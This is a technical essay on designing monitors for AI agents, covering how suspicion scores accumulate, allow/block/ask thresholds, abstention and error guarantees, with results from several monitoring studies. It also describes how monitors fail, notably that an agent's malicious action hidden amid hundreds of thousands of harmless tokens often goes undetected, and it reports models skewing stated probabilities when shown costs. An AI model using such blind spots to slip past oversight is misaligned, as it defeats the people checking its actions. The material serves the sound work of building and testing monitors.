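Scores, unlike verdicts, let weak evidence accumulate, even if the top of the scale is imprecise. An agent might list the files in a credentials folder, compress a directory, look up an unfamiliar server and test whether it can connect. Each action is common in honest work, so a monitor that judges them one at a time and reports only allow or block will allow them all, leaving the same record as an uneventful session.

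Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, so the odds at the start are 1 to 9,999. The agent then takes ten actions, each twice as likely to occur in a harmful session as in a harmless one. If the actions are independent within each kind of session, their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after ten actions = (1/9,999) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/9,999.

This is a probability of about 9%. After any single one of these actions, the probability would have been 0.02%, too low for any sensible threshold to flag. On a test set where half the examples are harmful, each action would have scored only 67%.

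In practice, a system adds the logarithms of the ratios. Actions more typical of harmless sessions must subtract from the total, and actions equally common in both leave it unchanged. A system that added up only the suspicious actions would eventually raise an alarm on any long session. A rule that flags a session as soon as one action crosses a threshold has a similar weakness. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, about 87% of harmless 200-action sessions will contain at least one flag.

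*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a statistical method for this kind of running total. The method multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive actions and raises an alarm when the product reaches a limit. For one agent, the limit is 1/α, where α is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. With α at 1%, the limit is 100, and the session above would cross it at the seventh action, when the product is 128. But the probability of harm at that point is only about 1.3%, because a 1% false-alarm rate is much higher than a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

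Experiments have so far shown mixed gains from such methods. *E-valuator* (2025) learns how a verifier's scores are distributed in successful and unsuccessful runs, and uses the ratio of the two distributions as running evidence. Schirmer and colleagues compared it with a much simpler rule that raises an alarm when any one score crosses a fixed threshold. They set the threshold on labeled conversations to limit the share of safe conversations that trigger an alarm. A version of E-valuator caught the largest number of harmful cases in conversations where people tried over several turns to get harmful answers, but the simple rule caught the largest number on a set of single exchanges. The simple rule also raised its correct alarms earlier on both. One likely reason for the small difference is that the guard model in the multi-turn test reread the whole conversation at each turn, so each score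 already included the earlier evidence.

Multiplying scores of that kind is a mistake because it counts the early turns repeatedly. The same error arises whenever actions depend on one another. If the ten suspicious actions are ten retries of one failing command, they provide only as much evidence as one action, and the probability stays at 0.02%. If they are five pairs of near-duplicates, it is about 0.3%. The multiplication is exact only if each ratio measures how much more likely the action is in a harmful session than in a harmless one, *given everything that came before it*.

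Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that multiplying the scores for each step can give the wrong probability even when every score is perfectly calibrated. If two steps each succeed half the time, multiplying gives a one-in-four chance that both succeed. But the true chance is one in two if the same toss decides both steps, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. They also found dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts and sees the results. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had. In chains of questions, they found a small effect in only one of four conditions. They measured success rather than suspicion, but suspicious actions probably depend on each other in the same way, since later actions build on earlier ones.

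Dependence can also come from the user. A security tester's agent may scan networks and open credential files all day with full permission. Suppose 1 in 100 harmless sessions is like this and always contains the ten suspicious actions. Then the ten together can be at most 100 times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one, however suspicious each looks. The probability of harm therefore can't exceed 1%, compared with the 9% from simple multiplication. More actions of the same sort would not raise this limit, but evidence about the user's job or permissions could.

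## Choosing between allow, block and ask

Whether to block an action that has a 9% chance of being harmful depends on how bad the harm would be, how bad a needless block would be, and whether there is anyone to ask.

### The rule for two responses

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful action run and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, allowing the action then costs *pH* and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is at least as cheap when *pH* ≥ (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

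block when *p* ≥ *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The threshold for blocking depends only on how bad a missed harm is relative to a false block. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a missed harm is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%, and at 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 4.8%.

When harm is rare, few actions reach even thresholds this low. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 99% from a monitor calibrated on a test set in which half the actions were harmful corresponds to a 9.0% chance of harm. That is just below the threshold at 10 to 1, so the monitor would allow the action.

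Severity enters the rule through *H*, so the probability threshold should differ from one action to another. Suppose a false block wastes five minutes. The threshold is then 50% for a command that might overwrite a scratch file that would take five minutes to redo, and about 1 in 6,000 for one that might wipe a database that would take 500 hours to rebuild.

The rule also works in reverse, to find how bad a missed harm can be, relative to a false block, before a design stops being worthwhile. At Anthropic's published error rates, for 10,000 actions of which 10 are harmful, the second stage of Claude Code's classifier removes about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more harmful action. The second stage is therefore worth having unless a missed harm is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. An unwanted force-push probably isn't that bad, but a leaked production password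 might be.

### Adding the option to ask

In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) propose computing an agent's repeated decisions once, from probabilities and losses, instead of having a language model choose afresh each time. They call such an agent a Bellman language model. In one of their examples, an automated test fails at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, either because a code change broke something (a regression) or because the test fails at random (an intermittent failure). The agent can mark the failure as intermittent, reverse the change or ask a person. Marking a regression as intermittent wastes two developer-hours, reversing a change that was fine wastes one, and asking a person takes 15 minutes whatever the cause.

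These responses correspond to allow, block and ask. Their average costs, in minutes, depend on the probability of a regression:

| Probability of a regression | Let it through | Reverse the change | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 57 | 15 |
| 12.5% | 15 | 52.5 | 15 |
| 33.3% | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| 75% | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| 90% | 108 | 6 | 15 |

Letting the failure through is cheapest below 0.125, reversing the change is cheapest above 0.75, and asking is cheapest in between. With *A* for the cost of asking, the general rule is

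ask when *A*/*H* < *p* < 1 − *A*/*B*.

If nobody were available to ask, the threshold between allowing and blocking would be 1/3. At that threshold, either choice loses 40 minutes on average, so asking can only be worthwhile if it loses less than that.

The loss from a missed harm affects only the lower limit of the range for asking. Suppose that loss rises to ten hours, which makes the ratio 10 to 1. The range then starts at 2.5% but still ends at 75%. A monitor that can only allow or block should block everything from 9.1% up. Most of what such a monitor blocks would therefore be better referred to a person when missed harms lose a lot of time and questions take little.

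All this assumes that the person always answers correctly. If they instead approve every harmless action but catch only half of the harmful ones, then with Mozilla's costs, asking is the best response only when the probability of harm is between 25% and 37.5%. If they catch fewer than 37.5% of harmful actions, asking is never the best response. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. Those testers saw the command among routine prompts, though, and someone who gets only a few questions might do better.

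Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how often the monitor asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate. A lower threshold for asking sends the reviewer more cases and makes each answer less useful. The best threshold therefore depends on the reviewer's current load.

### Where errors in the estimate matter

An error in the estimate matters only if it changes the response. In the Mozilla example, estimating 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 is harmless, because asking loses the least time at both values. Estimating 0.8 when the truth is 0.7 reverses a change that a person should have looked at, which loses 18 minutes on average instead of 15. Estimating 0.05 when the truth is 0.5 is much worse, because letting the failure through then loses an hour instead of 15 minutes.

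Vatsa and Eiers prove that this loss can never exceed the size of the error multiplied by the largest difference between the rates at which the responses' losses change with the probability. Here, as the probability goes from 0 to 1, the time lost by letting a failure through rises by two hours and the time lost by reversing the change falls by one. The largest difference is three hours, so an error of ten percentage points can waste at most 18 minutes.

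In the Mozilla data, for example, the uncalibrated system was right in 51 of the 71 validation cases (72%) where it was most confident of a regression. That is just below the 75% at which reversing a change becomes worthwhile. With only 71 cases, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 81%, so it may not have been below the threshold. Calibrating the weight the system gave to each piece of evidence cut the cost on test failures from $16.18 to $14.16 each.

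Developers should therefore use their limited labels on cases near the thresholds, which for a monitor of agents are at the top of the scale. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, thresholds of 2.5% and 75% correspond to scores of about 96.2% and 99.97% on a test set where half the actions are harmful. Harmful examples are scarcest and the estimates are least certain in this range.

### How developers set thresholds

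Some developers set thresholds from error rates instead of costs. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a monitor gives each record of an agent's run a number between 0 and 1. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent had no hidden side task. This is a reasonable way to compare monitors, since they all have the same false-positive rate. But the cost ratio implied by that rate depends on the base rate of harmful runs. Suppose a score at the threshold is twice as common in harmful runs as in innocent ones. The threshold is right for a cost ratio of 4.5 to 1 if 1 run in 10 is harmful, and for about 500 to 1 if 1 in 1,000 is.

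*ScopeJudge* (2026) covers agents that carry out authorized hacking and must stay within an agreed scope. If the monitor misses a violation, the agent attacks something off limits, whereas a false alarm only sends a legitimate call to a person. Because a miss is so much worse, the paper recommends two settings instead of the one with the highest F1 score. One keeps recall high at low cost, and the other raises recall as far as possible before precision collapses.

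Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a commercial monitor that lets customers choose the threshold for blocking, because a bank's security team wants stronger guarantees than someone building a personal website. The monitor rates each action's severity from 1 to 10. It always allows actions rated 1 to 3 and always blocks those rated 9 or 10. Customers set the threshold between these ranges. The default is 6, which Apollo Research chose by comparing models and thresholds on synthetic attacks and real coding sessions. With this setting, the monitor caught 92.9% of actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and blocked none with a severity of 1 to 3.

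Apollo Research acknowledges that the harm from any particular bad action is hard to quantify. But the rule needs only a ratio, and a team may be able to say how many needless interruptions it would accept to prevent one force-push over a shared branch, even if it can't quantify the harm of either.

Watcher's rating is an *expected* severity, so it also takes likelihood into account. If a malicious web page has hijacked an agent and the agent then asks to read a password file, the action scores high even though reading the file has not yet leaked anything. For rare harms, a single number like this could almost be enough if it were in the same units as *B*, such as minutes or dollars. When *p* is small, the expected loss from blocking is about *B* regardless of *p*, so the rule becomes "block when *pH* is at least *B*". Watcher's rating isn't in such units, and nobody knows how many actions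 rated 6 are as bad as one rated 8. A customer who sees a 6 also can't tell whether the action is likely to cause minor harm or has a small chance of causing a disaster.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

The argument for keeping the estimate separate from the decision has four premises:

1. The probability that an action is harmful depends on the action, the evidence about it and the base rate.
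2. The costs of mistakes change none of these. They change only which response is best at a given probability.
3. Costs differ between organizations and between kinds of action, and they change over time, so people will reuse the same estimates under different costs.
4. A model that sees the costs may let them influence the probability it reports.

If all four are true, developers should get the estimate from a model that was not given the costs, then apply the threshold in ordinary code.

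It is hard to dispute that probability depends on evidence, not costs. A monitor might investigate more thoroughly when the stakes are high and reach a different estimate, but only because it has found new evidence. The premise that scores are reused is about how teams work in practice. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett et al., 2026) points out that teams may store scores, recalibrate them, compare them across model versions or pass them to colleagues with different costs. Someone who uses each score once, for one purpose, can ignore this premise.

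If the estimate is influenced by how bad each error is, the monitor can wrongly block or wrongly allow an action. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false block, for example, the threshold for blocking is 9.1%. A monitor that raises a 6% estimate to 12% because misses are worse counts that difference twice, since the threshold already includes it, and blocks an action that should run. Lowering a 12% estimate to 6% lets through an action that the monitor should block.

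Some developers mix the two steps. The monitor prompt in *HARDE* (2026) includes a "threshold hint" and asks for an allow-or-block decision, a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and a reason, all in one reply. The developers could change the hint and rerun the same cases to test whether it affects the scores.

A developer could instead leave the whole decision to the model, but then the model's own attitude to risk would affect the result. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models choose which contracts to accept and compared their choices with the chances of success they had stated. Every model tested was risk-averse, turning down some contracts that were favorable on average by its own estimates. An organization may want that caution, but it should set the level itself.

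Vatsa and Eiers compared the two arrangements in a simulated coding task where they knew the true probabilities. When a standard algorithm chose each move using a language model's estimates, a task took 29.9 minutes on average, the same as with the true probabilities. When a language model chose the moves itself, a task took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. The model's estimates were good enough, so the extra time came from how it acted on them.

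### An experiment on stated costs

Kudum and colleagues tested whether telling a model the costs changes the probabilities it gives. For each of 360 issues from Python projects, they took one proposed patch that had passed a set of tests and one that had failed. Four AI reviewers judged these 720 patches: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex. The reviewers saw the issue, the patch and the surrounding code, but could not run anything. In most conditions, they also saw a warning or an all-clear based on a score from another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study included 15,792 responses.

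The main comparison used pairs of prompts that differed only in the stated severity of each error and the matching threshold. In one prompt, accepting a failing patch and rejecting a good one were equally bad, and the threshold was 50%. In the other, accepting a failing patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and the threshold was about 9.1%. In both cases, the model had to give the probability that the patch would fail and decide whether to accept or reject it. The probability should have been the same for both prompts because the patch and the evidence were the same.

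It moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. But language models also give different answers to the same prompt, and Kudum and colleagues measured this variation on a smaller set of cases. The table shows how much of the movement remained after subtracting it. It also shows the loss per issue at the 10-to-1 costs, where rejecting every patch gives a loss of exactly 1.

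| Reviewer | Average movement (points) | Movement beyond repeat variation, with 95% interval | Loss from the reviewer's own decisions | Loss from applying the threshold in code to the same probabilities | Loss from applying it to the equal-cost probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
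| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.3 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Much of the headline shift is therefore ordinary inconsistency. The costs account for about 2 to 7 points of it, and for DeepSeek their effect isn't clearly above zero. A shift of 2 to 7 points still matters when the threshold is 9.1%.

Surprisingly, in the controlled tests, three of the four reviewers gave *lower* probabilities of failure, by about 7 to 10 points on average, after learning that bad patches were expensive. Grok's average barely changed. The reviewers did respond sensibly to a change that should affect their estimates. When the prompt lowered the assumed failure rate from 50% to 10%, all four lowered their probabilities, by 9 to 24 points. More careful thought doesn't explain the response to costs, because the probabilities became less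 accurate, with the Brier score worsening by 0.032 on average.

Mistral's answers suggest one way that costs can affect the reported probability. When the researchers supplied an all-clear in the controlled tests, Mistral reported exactly the threshold printed in the prompt in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of the 80 matching cases under equal costs. The experiment doesn't show whether Mistral copied the number or decided to reject the patch and then gave a probability to match. Grok and GPT-5.5 never reported the exact threshold, so copying can't fully explain how costs affect the probabilities.

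At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, all four reviewers' decisions did worse than rejecting every patch. Failure to follow the rule was not the main reason. GPT-5.5 had the highest loss, even though its decisions matched its own probabilities 97% of the time and its probabilities were the most accurate of the four when the prompt gave no costs. Applying the threshold in code barely helped when the probabilities came from the 10-to-1 prompt, but it cut the loss for all four reviewers when they came from the equal-cost prompt.

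Almost all of that improvement came from rejecting nearly every patch. With the equal-cost probabilities, the code accepted at most 2.25% of the patches, and no reviewer had a loss below 1, which is the loss from rejecting them all.

Kudum and colleagues also built the recommended design. A reviewer estimated the risk without seeing the penalties for errors, and code calibrated the estimate, combined it with Gemini's score and applied the threshold. With equal penalties, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches. Its loss was 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, on average 0.07 less than with the calibrated reviewer alone. With penalties of 10 to 1, it accepted nothing. Half of the patches were bad, so accepting one required evidence strong enough to lower the estimated chance of failure from 50% to below 9.1%, and the scores were too weak for that. The best combined Brier score was 0.220, compared with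 0.250 for answering 50% every time.

An equally weak monitor of agents would make the opposite mistake and allow almost everything. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a typical action starts with a 0.1% probability of harm, far below the 9.1% threshold, and weak evidence would almost never raise it enough to cross. Separating the estimate from the decision prevents one kind of error, but it can't make up for a monitor that has trouble telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

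The experiment has other limits. The cost and the threshold changed together, so it is unclear which one moved the probabilities. The reviewers judged finished patches, not live actions, and "bad" meant failing an archived set of tests, which is little evidence about security. The experiment also doesn't show that the estimate needs its own model call. A single prompt might work if the model had to commit to a probability before it saw the costs. Developers can run the same check on any design by varying the stated costs on fixed cases and comparing the change in the probabilities with the variation between runs of identical prompts.

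### When a binary verdict is enough

A binary verdict with the right threshold works as well as a score if only one team uses it, the only responses are allow and block, and the relative severity of the two possible errors is fixed and known. For example, if allowing a harmful action is 10 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a 10% chance of harm and a 95% chance both lead to a block, so reporting the probability wouldn't change the outcome.

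The objection is correct in principle, but some evidence suggests that the effect is small in practice. Kudum and colleagues also ran their system with Gemini's score reduced to a warning or an all-clear. When costs were equal, the full score gave a slightly lower loss with three reviewers and a slightly higher one with Mistral. When costs were 10 to 1, there was no difference. At Mozilla, a fixed rule that reran a failed test once and then asked a person cost $13.23 per failure, which was not significantly different from the calibrated system's $14.16.

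However, these conditions are hard to meet. The threshold has to be in the right place, and with many monitors nobody can check whether it is, because an instruction such as "err on the side of blocking" doesn't correspond to any particular number. A badly placed threshold can be expensive. In the Mozilla test, a version that treated the more likely explanation as certain, equivalent to a threshold of 50%, cost $32.79 per failure, while a version that weighed the probabilities against the same costs, without planning ahead to gather more evidence, cost $16.49.

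A binary verdict also fails when its users weigh errors differently. Suppose a bank considers a missed harm 100 times as bad as a wrongly blocked action, while a hobbyist considers them equally bad, so that their thresholds for blocking are 1% and 50%. A shared monitor set for a ratio of 10 to 1 allows an action with a 5% chance of harm, which the bank would want to block, and blocks one with a 30% chance, which the hobbyist would want to allow. A single team has the same problem if the monitor lacks information about the stakes. For example, the monitor may flag a command that deletes a database because it has no record that someone backed the database up an hour ago. If the monitor reports a probability, the team can weigh it against the actual stakes, but if it reports only "block", the team can only accept or overrule it.

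A monitor that can ask needs a third verdict, but not necessarily a numerical score. "Allow", "ask" and "block" are enough if the harm from each kind of mistake and the burden of asking stay fixed. Developers need a score if they want to combine the verdict with other evidence, add up suspicion over a session or correct for a new base rate. A developer who expects to do any of this can let the monitor act on a binary verdict and still log the score.

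### Absolute prohibitions

Comparing expected losses treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100 hours of work as equal to a certain loss of six minutes, which some organizations won't accept. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, also caps the chance of a large loss. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is below a set limit and no greater than the loss from declining, and the chance of a loss above that limit is below a separate cap. With a limit of one hour and a cap of 1 in 10,000, the agent could not take a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100 hours, even though the expected loss is only six minutes.

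A few kinds of action, such as sending customer data to an outside server, should be prohibited outright, so that the monitor blocks them however harmless a particular case looks. Neither the agent nor a malicious web page can then get such an action approved by making it look safe. Treating the resulting harms as infinitely bad in the formula doesn't work, because the threshold drops to zero and the monitor has to block every action with any estimated chance of causing them, which is almost every action.

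In auto mode, Claude Code's "hard deny" rules block an action even when the user asks for it. To take the action anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organizations can add their own hard deny rules for their employees.

Watcher's rule that nobody can allow an action rated 9 or 10 looks similar, but it depends on a score. If the model rates a password leak 8 instead of 9, a customer's settings can let it through. Watcher also has a list of automatic denials, to which customers can add text patterns. These are closer to true prohibitions because they apply before any model evaluates the action.

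Even a rule without a score depends on recognizing the forbidden action, which can fail. The same upload can be routine or a leak depending on who can read the destination, so Claude Code now checks whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends anything to it. A classifier can still miss some attempts, as Anthropic's did in its original tests. Vatsa and Eiers suggest enforcing rules that must always hold by removing the forbidden actions from the agent's options. For example, an agent without network access can't upload customer data, even if its monitor would allow it. It can't make legitimate uploads either, so this approach suits actions that the agent rarely needs and that a person can do instead.

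## Abstention: when a monitor should decline to judge

To apply a cost threshold, a monitor needs a probability to compare with it, and sometimes it has no good basis for one. It can then abstain, declining to judge the action and ideally giving a reason. Abstaining is different from giving a middling score. A monitor might give a command 50% because it has seen everything relevant and half of such commands turn out harmful. More reading won't help, so someone has to weigh the costs and decide. But if the command deletes a folder whose contents the monitor can't see, the sensible response is to list the folder. Lin and colleagues describe a standard distinction between uncertainty that more data would reduce and uncertainty that it wouldn't, and argue that a single score is too coarse for agents.

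When harm is rare, a calibrated monitor with no evidence about an action gives it a low score, not a middling one. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor has learned nothing about this one, its score is 0.1%. An action that the monitor inspected thoroughly could get the same score. Suppose a harmful action would destroy 500 hours of work, so the expected loss from running either action is 30 minutes. A one-minute check that settles the question is worth doing for the uninspected action, but there is nothing left to check for the inspected one. The team can tell the two cases apart if the monitor reports what it couldn't see along with the score, as in "0.1%, contents of the folder not visible".

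### Ambiguous authorization

Sometimes a user's instructions don't make clear whether an action is authorized, and people find these cases hard to judge too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) asked three volunteers whether each of 106 changes that an agent might make in simulated office work was authorized. They could answer yes, no or unsure. They chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the 106 changes had no clear majority for yes or no. A monitor that can only allow or block would have to give a definite answer on those 28 changes, even though careful readers could not.

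When the volunteers reached a clear majority, it matched the benchmark's answer on 72 of 78 changes. They were also fairly good at recognizing when the agent needed to ask for clarification. They agreed that it did on 10 of the 13 tasks designed to be ambiguous, and that it didn't on 40 of the 48 others.

Claude Code's auto mode did badly on cases near this boundary. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Targets the user had authorized sat next to similar ones the user had not, such as a job with the same ticket number but a different owner. Auto mode's classifier judged 160 of the resulting actions. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorized actions (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorized ones (32%), so on this set a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorized.

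Ji and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the test in April 2026. But auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so many more users depend on how it handles difficult requests.

The errors seem likelier to come from missing information than from vague wording. The classifier receives no tool outputs, so it couldn't see which jobs existed or who owned them. Counting file edits that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier, 81% of unauthorized actions ran under the most explicit wording ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a"), 73% under the next most explicit and 88% under the vaguest ("my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention"). Ji and colleagues don't regard this as a clear trend. If the missing tool outputs are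 the cause, many of these cases only looked like ambiguous authorization, and checking the job list that the agent had probably already printed would have been faster than asking the user.

### Missing evidence

If the deciding fact is absent from the monitor's input, reading more carefully can't help. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) demonstrates this with agent transcripts that have the same distribution in harmful and harmless cases, so monitors can't do better than chance. Their results stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as the transcripts were lengthened from 2 turns to 64.

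The monitors did better when the researchers gave them a second transcript for comparison and a rule to apply. Even then, two of the seven that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. So a developer has to supply the missing evidence and also test whether the monitor can use it.

A monitor that abstains because it lacks a fact should name that fact, so that the agent or other software can fetch it. Claude Code has a similar rule for deleting a folder named only by a shell variable. It reports a block, but the monitor has in effect declined to judge until the agent writes out the path.

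### Unfamiliar cases

A monitor that has all the relevant facts can still be unreliable when a case is unlike those its developer tested it on. The monitor's own confidence does not reliably reveal this. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues) studied safety classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Updating the model can shift these numbers. A shift equivalent to a rotation of about one degree cut the classifiers' AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance, while their average confidence fell by only 14%. The classifiers made 72% of the resulting misclassifications with high confidence.

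A transcript can be unfamiliar to a monitor because of its length, which a developer can measure directly. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier test sets for monitors rarely include any above 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger placed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before sessions in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often than without the added activity.

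Attacks in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to find. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model not using extended reasoning. *Classifier Context Rot* also tested remedies, including a reminder after every tool call to look for dangerous actions, which helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Checking the session repeatedly as it grew also helped, because some checks came soon after the attack. Fine-tuning an older model on synthetic one-line attacks improved its detection of similar attacks, but not of subtle ones by a statistically significant amount.

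All three models have successors, which may do better. Still, a developer who has tested a monitor only up to 100,000 tokens can make it abstain on anything longer, or split the session into parts it can handle. This rule works even when the monitor reports high confidence.

### The reject rule and the risk-coverage curve

The theory of when to decline is called selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. In its classic form, usually credited to C. K. Chow's work from 1970, every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of *d*. A classifier should then decline whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is below 1 − *d*. With *d* = 0.1, it answers only when that probability is at least 90%. The range of probabilities for asking a person in the Mozilla example follows from the same rule, with unequal penalties for the two kinds of error.

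Under this rule, a monitor abstains only when the probability is middling. It would allow the deletion of the uninspected folder, which scored 0.1%, because it is nominally 99.9% sure that this is harmless. A monitor therefore also needs to check directly for missing evidence and unfamiliar input, for example by confirming that the target is visible and that the transcript is within the tested length.

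The costs can also be hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. The alternative is to fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, as opposed to the cost-based model.

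El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the underlying compromise the risk-coverage trade-off. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = answered cases / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / answered cases

To trade one for the other, a developer sorts labeled cases by the classifier's confidence in its answers and moves the threshold for answering. The resulting pairs of risk and coverage form the risk-coverage curve. Here is an invented monitor that labels 500 test actions harmful or harmless:

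| Answer if confidence is at least | Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Upper bound on true risk (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 40% | 2 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 60% | 6 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 80% | 15 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.65 | 460 | 92% | 30 | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| 0 | 500 | 100% | 48 | 9.6% | 11.5% |

The fifth of cases with the lowest confidence contains 33 of the 48 errors, so abstaining on those cases removes most of the errors while reducing coverage by only a fifth. This method depends only on the order of the confidence values, so they don't have to be calibrated.

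### Guaranteeing an error rate

Suppose that the developer wants no more than 5% of the monitor's answers to be wrong. The table seems to permit a threshold of 0.80, where 3.8% were wrong, but 15 errors in 400 might be a lucky sample. The last column allows for luck. For *k* errors among *n* answered cases, the bound is the largest error rate *R* for which

Pr(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ,

where δ is the tolerated chance of being wrong about the bound, here 10%. Starting from the strictest threshold, the developer lowers it for as long as the bound stays under 5%. That stops at 0.90, with a coverage of 60%. The margin for luck costs 20 percentage points of coverage, which a larger set of labeled cases would reduce.

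Geifman and El-Yaniv search the thresholds in a different order and correct for the number they try. They applied their method to a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image set. To guarantee with 99.9% probability that at most 1% of its answers would be wrong, the network had to abstain on about a fifth of the pictures. When tested on new pictures, it answered 78.6% of them and got 0.92% of those wrong.

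The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, and a poor measure only lowers coverage. But it assumes the labeled cases are a random sample from the same source as future cases. A new agent, a new tool or an attacker who studies the monitor can break that assumption. The guarantee also applies only to the average error across all the cases the monitor judges, so a monitor could meet a 5% error limit while misjudging every case of a leaked credential, if such cases are rare.

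A 5% limit on errors is also too weak for agent monitors when harm is rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that allows everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time, so it meets the limit with full coverage. The developer has to guarantee a limit on something more useful, such as the share of *allowed* actions that are harmful. To show with 90% confidence that this share is below 1 in 2,000, someone would have to label about 4,600 randomly chosen allowed actions and find no harmful ones.

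### Language models as judges

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied selective prediction to language models that judge which of two texts is better. Their method guarantees that the judge's answers agree with the human majority at a chosen rate. They set the thresholds on about 500 labeled comparisons and repeated the test over 1,000 random splits of the data.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the selective system judged 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of the splits, in line with its 90% guarantee. Two simpler methods met the target much less often. One accepted GPT-4's judgment whenever its confidence was at least 85%, as if that figure were calibrated. It covered 95% of the pairs but met the target in only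 0.1% of the splits. The other set the threshold from GPT-4's observed error rate, without allowing for chance, and met the target in 54% of the splits.

To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted the model several times with different examples of human choices and averaged the resulting probabilities. On another set of comparisons, this cut GPT-4's expected calibration error from 21.7% to 9.5%. The system also tried cheaper models first and passed a comparison to GPT-4 only when their confidence was too low.

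Human annotators also agreed less on the pairs where the system abstained. On average, 81.5% sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the pairs it judged. This is some evidence that abstention can reflect real ambiguity and not just quirks of the model. The guarantee also held when Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on texts from some chatbots and tested them on texts from others. That is a mild change in the data, though, since none of the chatbots was trying to fool the judge.

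Several papers extend the method. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a second mode of evaluation for uncertain cases before the judge abstains, which raises coverage and keeps the guarantee. This extension is the most relevant to agent monitors, because the natural response to missing evidence is to look again with more information. However, it needs the model's token probabilities, which many providers don't return. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted comparisons using an uncertainty measure designed to offset judges' known biases, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges.

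According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), earlier guarantees covered only a choice between two options. Its method handles more than two by first narrowing the options and then picking one only if the judge is confident enough. All of this work concerns judgments of text, and nobody seems to have shown a comparable guarantee for a monitor that looks for rare harmful actions by an agent.

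### Comparing with random abstention

Abstaining lowers the number of wrong answers on average, even if the monitor chooses the cases at random. If a monitor would be wrong on a share *r* of all cases and answers a random share *c* of them, its wrong answers fall to an average of *c* × *r* of all cases. A monitor's abstentions should therefore be compared with random abstention at the same coverage. The monitor in the table above is clearly choosing well, since it gives 6 wrong answers at 60% coverage, while random abstention would leave about 29.

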